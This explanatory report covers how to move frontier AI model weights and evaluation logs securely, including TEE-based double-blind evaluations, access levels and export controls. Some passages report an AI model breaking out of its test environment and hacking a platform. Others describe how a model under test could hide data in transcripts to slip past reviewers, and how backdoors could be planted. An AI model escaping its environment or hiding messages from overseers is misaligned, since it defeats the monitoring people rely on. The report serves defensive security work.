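# Moving Frontier Model Weights and Evaluation Logs Out of Secured Environments

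## What leaves a secured environment, and what can go wrong

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, and governments that test them, keep the models on isolated computers to prevent copying and tampering. Some material still has to leave. A developer may need to install a model in another data centre or give it to an outside evaluator, a regulator may ask for test results, and investigators may need the records of a test that went wrong. Moving this material is a security risk, because the theft of a model cannot be undone. Recipients also need evidence that they have the right files and that the files are unaltered.

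### Weights, logs and the places that hold them

*Model weights* are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Together with the model's code, they are enough to run it. The research organisation RAND (2024) studied how developers could protect weights from theft. It defined a *frontier model* as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development, a relative definition with no fixed size or score.

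An *evaluation log* is the record of a test run on a model. It contains the prompts, outputs, tool calls (commands the model uses to operate other software), scores and settings. A *transcript* is the record of a single attempt at a task.

A *secured environment* is any isolated place where an organisation holds weights or runs tests, from a locked-down cloud account to a guarded room of machines with no outside connection. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the related term *security domain* for a domain with one security policy and one authority in charge. The single authority matters in a transfer because the sender's rules stop applying at the boundary. A *one-way transfer* uses a route that lets data leave but nothing return.

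Engineers, confusingly, use the word *enclave* for two things of very different size. In networking it means a group of machines isolated from other networks. The *Enclave* entry in SPARTA, a security reference for space systems, defines it strictly as standalone equipment that does not interact with other networks at all, unlike a demilitarised zone, where firewalls let traffic pass in both directions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, uses *weight enclave* in the network sense, for the isolated part of a network where systems have direct access to the weights.

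In processor design, an enclave is much smaller. Microsoft's *Secure Enclaves (Trusted Execution)* defines it as an isolated region of code and data within one application's memory, where only code inside the region can access the data. If the processor enforces the isolation, as with Intel's SGX, the region is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), which the host machine should be unable to read or alter. Microsoft also uses "enclave" for a version that relies on Windows software and needs no special hardware.

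A network enclave keeps out other machines, but an administrator inside it may still be able to copy the weights. A TEE should keep out the administrator as well, and it can run on a rented server with an internet connection. If a contract says the weights "stay in the enclave", the reader needs to know which kind of enclave it means.

### Hashes, signatures and encryption

A *hash* is a short string that serves as a file's fingerprint. The hash function SHA-256, for example, computes a 32-byte hash from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The sender computes the hash before the transfer and the recipient computes it again afterwards. If the two match, the file arrived unchanged. This check works only if the recipient gets the sender's hash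 by a route the attacker does not control, because an attacker who can replace the file can also replace a hash sent with it.

A *digital signature* mostly solves that problem. The sender keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The sender uses the private key to compute a signature over the file's hash, and anyone can use the public key to check that a holder of the private key signed exactly that hash. The recipient still has to be sure whose public key it is. A signature is also no evidence that the contents are true, because a developer can validly sign a false test result.

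*Encryption* scrambles a file so that nobody without the key can read it. It protects the file while it crosses a network or travels by courier on a disk, but the protection ends when the recipient decrypts the file. The sender therefore has to deliver the key separately and trust whoever receives it.

All of these tools depend on computations that nobody knows how to reverse quickly. That assumption became somewhat less certain in December 2026, when three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.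 The NSA wants a faster move to post-quantum algorithms, which should withstand quantum computers, and its guidance suggests larger versions of older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Days before the announcement, the AI company Anthropic had published theoretical results that lowered its own long-term confidence in structured lattices, a type of mathematics used in post-quantum encryption. The NSA left its lattice-based standards unchanged.

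The practical worry in a transfer is delayed theft. In CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt once they can. Someone who records encrypted weights in transit could use them after obtaining the key or breaking the encryption. Newer models overtake a frontier model fairly quickly, so breaking the encryption might matter a great deal after two years but would probably matter little after fifteen.

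### Two example cargoes

The first item to leave is a set of weights with 1 trillion parameters at one byte each, or 1 terabyte (TB) in total. This size is plausible, since RAND already put frontier models in the terabytes in 2024. Developers rarely move such a file. A reviewer who opens it sees a trillion numbers and can't tell from reading them what the model does or whether someone has changed a few of them.

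The second item is an evaluation log of 10,000 transcripts at 200 kilobytes (kB) each, or 2 gigabytes (GB) in total, which is one five-hundredth the size of the weights. Logs move often because evaluators, regulators and colleagues all want them. They are also readable, so they can reveal secrets directly. A transcript can contain a password the model came across during the test, the developer's confidential instructions to the model, or a working recipe for something dangerous that the test was designed to elicit.

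An evaluation log can be in readable form and still be too long for a person to read in full. A 200 kB transcript holds roughly 33,000 words of English, which take more than two hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that rate, the whole log takes about 22,000 hours, or eleven working years.

Real collections can be larger still. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found three real-world incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500 (quoted in Willison, 2026). At that rate, a log of 10,000 transcripts would probably contain no such run, and if it did contain one, a reviewer who read a sample of a hundred would almost certainly miss it.

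### Five failures

A transfer can fail in five ways: someone steals the weights or logs, someone alters them, the sender releases the wrong content, the content goes to a recipient with no right to it, or nobody can check afterwards what happened.

**Theft** threatens the weights most. RAND argues that weights embody everything a developer spent on data, computing power and research, while to use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret, and a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (about 750 words), though these figures are now old.

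A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove the model's safety restrictions. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security researcher Justin Cappos calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless" once the weights are public, and the same reasoning applies to stolen weights. RAND counted one known case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly. How well developers would resist an attack by a state today is uncertain. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, but Reuters could not verify this. A stolen log can also do harm, but only through what its transcripts contain.

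**Alteration** is also worse for the weights, because the recipient can learn so little by inspecting them. An attacker who retrains the model slightly and substitutes the new file can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger the attacker knows. Ordinary tests may well miss it. RAND's study leaves out this danger and covers only theft, copying and mimicry, whereas Thiergart and colleagues make integrity an objective alongside confidentiality. Logs are easier to alter convincingly, since an attacker need only change "fail" to "pass", but someone with a second copy can find the change and understand it. Hashes and signatures expose both kinds of tampering, provided the sender computed them before the attacker reached the file.

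**Release of the wrong content** is mainly a danger with logs. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that its public website for viewing transcripts had inadvertently exposed a way to query the underlying database. By default, queries reached only public data, but a bug gave access to unpublished evaluation data. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally loaded data from sensitive models too. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that attackers had probed the same interface, apparently without discovering the bug.

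Signatures would not have helped METR, because the data was genuine and came from METR's own system. Somebody had to notice that it was in the wrong place. The equivalent mistake with weights is sending the wrong version of a model, such as one saved before safety training. The sender can catch this by comparing the file's hash with the approved version's.

An **unauthorised recipient**, unlike a thief, is given the files by the sender. This risk arises more often with logs than with weights because more people ask for logs. Even within one organisation, the right to read a log can depend on the model it came from. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes access controls that let researchers view transcripts only from models they are authorised for. Those controls no longer apply once a file leaves the platform, and a recipient can forward 2 GB in minutes. Sending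 weights to the wrong recipient is much more serious and may also breach export-control law.

**A record that nobody can check** is a failure even if the rest of the transfer went perfectly. If the sender can rewrite the record, a regulator who asks a year later which file went to whom has to trust the sender's answer. The problem is worst for logs, because a log is itself evidence about a model. A recipient of the weights can run the model and see how it behaves, but a reader of a log usually cannot repeat the tests, and so depends on a record that ties the transcripts to one version of the model, one set of settings and a complete set of runs. Completeness is the hardest of these to verify, because if a sender drops the ten worst of 10,000 transcripts before signing the rest, every hash and signature will still be valid.

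### What a one-way route stops

Most network connections carry traffic in both directions even when a file moves in only one. The receiving computer sends back acknowledgements, for instance, and an attacker can use this return path to exploit a fault in the sending software or to give commands to malware already inside the secured environment. A data diode is hardware that can physically transmit in only one direction, so an outsider cannot send anything back through that connection. The sender also cannot use it to get confirmation that the file arrived intact.

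An outbound data diode does not restrict what goes out. A password in one of the 10,000 transcripts can leave through it as easily as through any other cable. When the weights themselves are being transferred, the diode allows data to flow in the direction a thief would want.

Deliberate leaks are harder to spot than careless ones. Suppose an intruder, or the model under test, hides one byte in each transcript by choosing between two equally natural wordings in eight places. A human reviewer would be very unlikely to notice. The log of 10,000 transcripts would then carry 10 kB of hidden data, enough for about 300 encryption keys of 32 bytes each. Smuggling out the weights at this rate would take 100 million such logs. It would take 500 logs even if they consisted entirely of disguised weight data.

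The weights' size therefore gives them some protection that small secrets lack. Thiergart and colleagues exploit this difference with an outbound cap, a hardware limit on how much data can leave per unit of time. At 1 megabit per second, for example, the log would take about four and a half hours to leave and the weights would take 93 days. The draft acknowledges that the cap works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave.

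The guarantee also covers only the one-way route. Software updates, new hardware, training data and staff still enter the secured environment by other routes, and an attack can enter with them. The one-way route does not protect the recipient from malicious files.

### The order of steps

Some steps in a transfer undo or invalidate others, so the order matters:

1. The sender decides whether the weights have to leave at all. If the recipient can do the work with the model in place, the largest theft risk disappears.
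2. The sender establishes which laws apply to this cargo and this recipient, and which security rules govern the boundary. A missing licence can stop the transfer, so this comes before any technical work.
3. The sender chooses a route that suits the size of the cargo and those rules.
4. For a log, reviewers check the content and remove what must not leave. They do this before anyone signs the release copy, because every deletion changes the hash. The sender keeps the original and its hash inside.
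5. The sender hashes the final files, lists them in a signed *transfer manifest* with their origin, destination and approvals, and encrypts the cargo.
6. The recipient decrypts the files, checks the signature and recomputes the hashes before loading or relying on anything.
7. Both sides complete a record that outsiders can audit. The sender has to open it at the first step, since nobody can reliably reconstruct an approval afterwards.
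8. Outsiders who later receive outputs attributed to the model check that this model, in this version, produced them.

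## Deciding whether the weights have to leave

Most outsiders who ask for access to a model want to learn something about it, and they can often do so without a copy of the weights. But most alternatives to sharing the weights reveal the evaluator's tests to the developer. The best arrangement depends on what each side needs to keep secret and what the evaluator wants to study.

### Secrets on both sides

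Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the *mutual privacy problem*. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and $R_E$ what the evaluator requires from the owner. In the other direction, let $P_E$ be what the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ what the owner requires. The problem is mutual if there is an overlap in both directions:

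$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

Developers want to hide the weights, architecture, training data and workings of their safeguards, but evaluators can do better work if they have some of these. Evaluators may also want a version of the model without safety training, to measure the most it can do.

Evaluators want to hide their test questions. A developer that sees the questions may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then mean little. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons can also be dangerous in themselves. The developer doesn't need to read the questions, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The simplest way to check is to watch what the evaluator does, but that reveals the questions.

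Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official emissions test and changed how the cars ran during it. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the model throughout.

There is a reasonable case for letting the developer watch. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the auditors' method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give evaluators more access and information instead, even if evaluators spend time rediscovering known problems. That reply is weaker when evaluators have only a few days, as they often do.

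### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can learn | What the developer can learn | Research it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator receives the weights | The weights and architecture, permanently | Nothing about the tests | Anything the evaluator has the hardware and skill to do |
| The developer receives the tests | The results the developer reports | The questions, and often the grading method | Fixed tests that the developer can run |
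| The evaluator uses the developer's interface | Outputs, plus any internals the interface exposes | Every prompt and response, unless it keeps no logs | Prompting, and sometimes fine-tuning or work on internals |
| Both sides put their secrets in a TEE | Results that the agreed code releases, and possibly the architecture | The agreed code, and any results released to the developer | Whatever both sides approve in advance |

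Sending the weights gives the evaluator the most freedom and the developer the least protection. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023 without restricting access to the underlying files. Somebody then put the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A confidentiality agreement may deter an evaluator from leaking the weights, but the developer can't retrieve them after a leak.

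If the evaluator sends its tests instead, it should assume it can use them only once. It also has to trust that the developer ran them on the right model. A developer could test a cautious version and release a more useful one, and an evaluator that sees only a table of scores would struggle to notice.

The usual compromise is an interface through which the evaluator sends prompts to a model on the developer's servers and reads the replies, much as a paying customer does. The developer may promise not to log the prompts, but the evaluator generally cannot check. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, considered the risk of logging serious enough to make a separate "semi-private" set of questions for models behind commercial interfaces, and they tested OpenAI's o3 only on that set. Google DeepMind staff are more confident in such promises. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting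 the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that zero-logging rules and contracts have long kept outside prompts confidential. That may well be true, but an evaluator cannot independently confirm it.

Interfaces also leak a little about the model. If the interface returns the probability of each possible next word, an evaluator can work out some details of the model's architecture, such as the width of its internal layers. A user who sends enough queries can train an imitation on the answers, a method called *distillation*. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models.

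A neutral intermediary could also be allowed to see both sides' secrets. This would need no new technology, but both sides would have to agree on whom to trust, and the developer would have to give up some control. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an attempt to use a processor instead of a human intermediary.

### How much access an evaluation needs

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including the levels below it, and matches each to a standard named in the code.

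| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts, outputs and the model's written reasoning; versions saved during training; a version without safety training | Instructions given to the deployed model; list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Word probabilities; fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; responses of the safety filters | Deployment settings; detailed methods of internal evaluations | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
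| AL3, "white-box" | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own objective; direct access to the safety filters | Full internal reports and transcripts; breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

*Activations* are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. *Gradients* measure how a small change to each weight would change the result. Both help an evaluator find behaviour that prompting misses, such as a backdoor.

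The match with the code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, based on what companies have published about their practice. That practice often falls short of even AL1. For example, the research group Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the code lists 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues still think the large developers could clearly reach AL2. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

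None of these levels requires the weights to leave. A developer can provide activations and gradients through an interface while the weights stay on its servers, or invite evaluators to work on its premises. Negotiators who assume that deeper access requires a transfer may send weights needlessly.

The labels can add to the confusion. Charnock and colleagues list activations, gradients and fine-tuning under AL3. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels, but their AL3 includes full access to the weights. An agreement that grants "AL3 access" should therefore state whether the evaluator may read or copy the weights.

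Hurel and colleagues wrote for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The taskforce consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and the security industry. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. Permission to read a model's internals rates high for theft, and ordinary prompting rates medium because of distillation. Access to evaluation data is among the least risky kinds overall but rates high for accidental exposure, which fits METR's experience with its transcript database.

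The taskforce found that every kind of access carries some risk, and that permission to change a model's internals carries the most because an attacker could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. That finding probably overstates the danger of a well-run evaluation. An evaluator who fine-tunes a disposable copy can corrupt only that copy, which puts the public at risk only if somebody later deploys or steals it. The developer can limit that risk by deleting the copy when the work ends.

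Another finding is that stolen passwords and accounts left open after an evaluation make every other risk worse. Credentials should therefore expire automatically, whichever arrangement the parties choose. To protect the weights from theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend TEEs and environments that do not allow exports, and they make the developer responsible for both.

The study's ratings are expert judgements, offered as indicative. Google supported the project. The study doesn't cover access by regulators and law enforcement, so it gives little guidance on whether a government should receive a copy of the weights.

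### A TEE evaluation, step by step

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so a trusted execution environment for an evaluation has to cover the GPU, the main processor and the connection between them. Google Cloud, for instance, offers machines that encrypt traffic between the two processors.

The difficulty is that the developer has to send its weights to a machine whose state it can't see directly, and so does the evaluator with its questions. *Remote attestation*, a hardware-signed statement of which code and configuration a machine is running, allows each of them to check the machine first. A typical evaluation goes as follows:

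1. **The parties agree on the code.** Each provides a mock version of its secret, such as a tiny model with random weights and a few invented questions. The evaluator uses these to write the test program. Both sides read the program and the rules on who receives which results, and then sign them.
2. **The hardware measures what it loads.** As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software, from the firmware up to the test program. The resulting hashes are called *measurements*.
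3. **The machine attests.** The processor signs the measurements with a key that only the hardware should hold. The signed report also contains a random number the checker has just supplied, so that nobody can replay an old report, and a public key that the TEE has generated for this session. Each party, or a service it trusts, checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved code.
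4. **Each party releases its decryption key.** The weights and questions can travel to the machine in encrypted form beforehand. Once the report passes, the developer sends the key for the weights and the evaluator sends the key for the questions, both encrypted so that only this TEE can open them.
5. **The program runs.** The TEE decrypts the weights and questions in protected memory, puts each question to the model and records the answers. The administrator of the machine should see only encrypted data.
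6. **The results leave.** The program encrypts each result for the party entitled to it. If the rules require approval, someone reviews the results before they go further. The TEE then shuts down and erases its memory.

Attestation shows that the approved program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the evaluator hides a line that copies the weights into the results and the developer's reviewers miss it, every measurement will still match. Limiting the output size is a useful second defence. With a limit of 2 GB, the size of the example log, one run could leak at most one five-hundredth of a 1 TB model, though repeated runs could leak more.

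Developers should also measure critical data and never trust data they haven't measured, a lesson that Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) draws from a system built on AMD and Nvidia hardware. For example, if the test program reads an unmeasured settings file when it starts, the host could edit that file to switch on debugging logs that contain the prompts, and the attestation would still pass.

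### The pilots

The non-profit OpenMined organised a trial in 2024 with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used stand-ins for both secrets. They used GPT-2, an open model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology problems, in place of the institute's questions. The TEE ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an Nvidia H100 GPU with AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects a whole virtual machine. Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that checked the attestations.

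The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files into the TEE, running the test and delivering the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent the rest writing the evaluation and agreeing to it. Trask and colleagues regard this human time as the main result because they were testing whether two organisations could approve a joint computation. They treat the computing delay as ordinary engineering.

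The trial gave little evidence about security, because the files were public and nobody had a reason to attack them. It also revealed the model's architecture to the researcher who wrote the test. This was harmless for GPT-2, but a company with a secret architecture would object. Bucknall and colleagues call that disclosure a significant limitation, along with the trial's restriction to benchmarking.

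Google DeepMind announced a pilot with real secrets on 27 August 2026, in which two organisations separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate. AILuminate is a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

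The parties approved the code through attestation before the encrypted prompts and weights entered the TEE, which ran on Google's cloud. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its run. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and that neither evaluator could see the weights. PySyft, OpenMined's software, handled the submission and approval of code in both the 2024 trial and this pilot.

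Google DeepMind and OpenMined both call this the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. OpenMined's reason is that the 2024 trial used only public material. Both organizations took part in the pilot and benefit from the description, so it is best treated as their claim. "Frontier-class" is also generous, because Flash-Lite was the lightest model in its family and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, more than a year before the announcement.

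The announcement omits the scores, the number of prompts, the time and cost of the work, and the model of processor. It refers readers to a technical report for the method and findings. Isaac and colleagues say that the evaluators could not see the weights, but not whether they could see the architecture. The pilot is decent evidence that a large company's lawyers and security staff will accept the arrangement for a real product, but much weaker evidence that they would accept it for their most capable unreleased model, where a leak would do far more damage.

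### Objections

**Trust in the chip maker.** The procedure depends on the key that signs the attestation. Anyone who obtains such a key, or can make the manufacturer misuse one, can produce a valid report for a machine that protects nothing. Trask and colleagues note that anyone could run the service that checks the reports, so the parties don't have to trust Microsoft or Nvidia to do the checking. But they still rely on the manufacturer for the keys and the chip's design.

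This may be acceptable to a developer, since it already runs its models on the same companies' chips. A foreign government testing an American model on an American cloud has more reason to hesitate.

Design faults are probably a more likely problem than dishonest manufacturers. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to read data out of processor TEEs. GPU TEEs are newer, and Nvidia's was still in public beta during the 2024 trial. Outside reviews may not cover the hardware. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, a different Google system, but the agreed scope excluded the underlying AMD platform.

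**Physical attacks.** Chip makers generally don't design their TEEs to resist attackers who can attach equipment to the circuit board. In 2025, academic researchers used inexpensive probes on the connection between processor and memory to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors. An attacker with such a key can imitate a TEE and ask the other party to release its secrets.

It therefore matters who houses the machine. Trask and colleagues argue that either party or a cloud company can host the TEE, because the design does not require trust in the host. That holds against software attacks, but the host also has physical access to the machine. In the August 2026 pilot, Google housed the machine meant to hide the prompts from Google. This weakness is tolerable because Google would risk a scandal for only some benchmark questions. If the evaluator housed a machine containing a leading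 model's weights, the prize would be far larger and could justify a far more expensive attack. A TEE on the evaluator's premises is therefore a poor reason to let such weights leave. They are safer in the developer's own data centre or at a guarded site run by a third party.

**Scale.** An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory, so the 1 TB example model would need at least 13 of them before counting working memory. Every GPU would have to attest, and the traffic between them would need protection. Encryption hides the content of that traffic but not necessarily its timing, and an observer might infer something about the model from the timing. Trask and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for larger clusters.

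Human approval may be the tighter limit. Evaluators often revise their tests after seeing the first results. If each of 50 revisions took as much joint discussion as the single test in 2024, the two sides would spend about 22 hours on calls. They could approve a flexible program in advance, but giving the evaluator more freedom also creates more ways to extract the weights. Tests in which the model uses the internet are harder still, because they require an outside connection, which the TEE is meant to block.

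**Research that needs the model's internals.** A trusted execution environment (TEE) can compute activations and gradients as easily as it can answer prompts. For instance, a researcher could train a small classifier on the activations to detect deception and export only its accuracy. This works well if the researcher knows in advance what to measure.

Much research on internals is exploratory, though. Researchers look at the activations, notice something odd and decide what to examine next. Activations released from the TEE may reveal enough to reconstruct parts of the model, but without them researchers have little to guide their next step. Researchers also need to know that a layer exists before they can write code for it, and telling them discloses some of the architecture. OpenMined has been working on ways to let evaluators propose such code without seeing the full design, but neither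 pilot tested this kind of research. For now, working on the developer's premises or through a specially built interface is probably more practical, although it lets the developer watch.

### When the weights have to move

An evaluator with a fixed list of 10,000 prompts does not need the weights. An interface is enough unless the prompts are sensitive, in which case a TEE is worth the extra work. A regulator who wants to know how a model performed usually needs the log, and one who doubts the log can ask to repeat the test on the same version of the model. In all of these cases the weights can stay with the developer.

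Installation on a classified network is the clearest exception. The users' prompts are secret and must not reach the developer, and the network has no outside connection. This rules out both an interface and a TEE in the developer's data centre. The weights have to go to the data, as they did when OpenAI installed a model at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The same is true for companies and governments that require a model to work without any outside connection, for example on a ship.

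Commercial deployment can also require moving the weights. A developer that runs out of computing capacity may have to serve its model from another company's data centre. The developer can still control the decryption keys and release them only to machines that pass attestation. This reduces the number of people who could copy the weights, though this protection may not withstand physical attacks.

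Less commonly, investigators suspect the developer's own systems. If an intruder may have altered the weights, or staff may have misled an evaluator about which version it tested, investigators can't rely on an interface that the developer operates. They may need a copy of the weights taken under supervision, but that copy can often stay on the developer's site in a sealed environment that the investigators control.

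A TEE may still be useful after the weights have moved. On a classified network, it could keep them from local administrators who have no need to copy them. Machines there would have to check attestations offline, so the operators would need to bring in the chip maker's certificates beforehand. The certificates will gradually go out of date, and if the chip maker revokes a compromised key, a disconnected machine will keep accepting it until someone carries in an update. The developer also can't cancel access from outside. It can give the decryption key an expiry date, but a customer who depends on the model in an emergency may refuse one.

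## When export-control law requires a licence

Most transfers of weights or logs out of the United States probably need no export licence in December 2026. The US government had one control specifically for model weights, never enforced it, and removed it in November. A transfer can still need a licence because of where the file goes, who receives it, what they plan to do with it, or what a log contains. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter. It did this to Anthropic in June 2026, and Anthropic switched off two models the same day.

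The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The EAR cover most civilian goods, software and technology, including *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter can owe civil penalties for an honest mistake, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

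### Sending a file and showing it

The EAR apply to four kinds of transfer, and only the first looks like an export in the everyday sense.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States by any means | An engineer in California uploads weights to a server in Dublin |
| Reexport | Sending the item from one foreign country to another | The Dublin office forwards the weights to Tokyo |
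| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | The Dublin office gives its copy to an Irish customer |
| Deemed export | Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | A Canadian employee in California reads controlled technical notes |

US export rules still apply to a file after it leaves the country. An evaluator in London who receives American weights and forwards them to a colleague in Delhi is reexporting them, and has to check whether that requires a licence.

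Deemed exports surprise people most, since nothing crosses a border. They are regulated because a foreign engineer who has learned how to make something can take the knowledge home. A training deck from the chip-industry association SEMI (2026) lists phone calls, e-mail, computer access, conference talks and factory tours among the ways a deemed export can happen. Technology is released only when the person actually inspects it or receives it in speech or writing. Sharing a password to a folder is not a release until somebody uses it, but a company without access records will struggle to prove that nobody did.

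A *foreign person* here is someone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident and has no protected status, such as asylum. BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The equivalent rule abroad, the *deemed reexport*, covers showing technology in Dublin to someone who is neither Irish nor American.

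Deemed-export rules cover technology and source code but not *object code*, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. It is unclear which of these categories model weights fit. They resemble object code because people can't read them like source code and a computer uses them directly, but the government classed them as technology in its one attempt to control them. A cautious developer would treat giving a foreign employee a copy of the weights as a possible deemed export.

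Most exports do not need a licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. Information that its owner has published without restrictions is generally outside the EAR, so a developer that has already released its weights for anyone to download needs no licence to send somebody another copy.

### The control on weights, 2025–2026

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 to restrict the spread of advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. The rule gave weights their own entry on the list of controlled items, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology.

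The entry covered closed models that took at least $10^{26}$ computational operations to train, and Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that later fine-tuning counted towards the total. A common approximation for the number of operations is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. If the example model used all of its trillion parameters for every token, it would have reached the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a frontier model. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. At one tenth, the model would have needed about 170 trillion tokens.

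BIS exempted three groups of models. The first was models with published weights. The second was closed models that a developer had built from published weights, if the extra training took no more than $10^{25}$ operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher. The third was closed models that had taken fewer operations to train than the most powerful published model, so each larger open release would have exempted every closed model trained with fewer operations. According to Mondaq, BIS believed when it issued the rule that no existing model met the criteria.

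Exporters would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists 18 allies, including Canada, Japan and the UK, for which BIS would normally have approved applications. BIS would normally have refused applications for all other countries. The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies had trained abroad on chips covered by the US rules.

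Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, a decision that GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) later examined. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

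On 19 November 2026, an interim final rule took effect that removed both 4E091 and the provision on foreign-trained weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", is Federal Register document 2026-23529 (PolicyRisk, *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*), and its regulatory identifier is RIN 0694-AK50 (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). BIS is accepting comments until mid-January 2027 and could still revise the rule. Compliance checklists from 2025 that classify weights under 4E091 are out of date.

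### What the November rule does to data centres

The new rule covers chips, but it can affect where a developer puts its weights. A supplier needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5. That group is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo.

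The threshold is a *total processing performance* (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, of 12 million, summed over all the chips in use for those companies. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Each copy of the example model uses 13 or more H100s, so a few copies would stay far below the threshold, but a busy commercial service might not.

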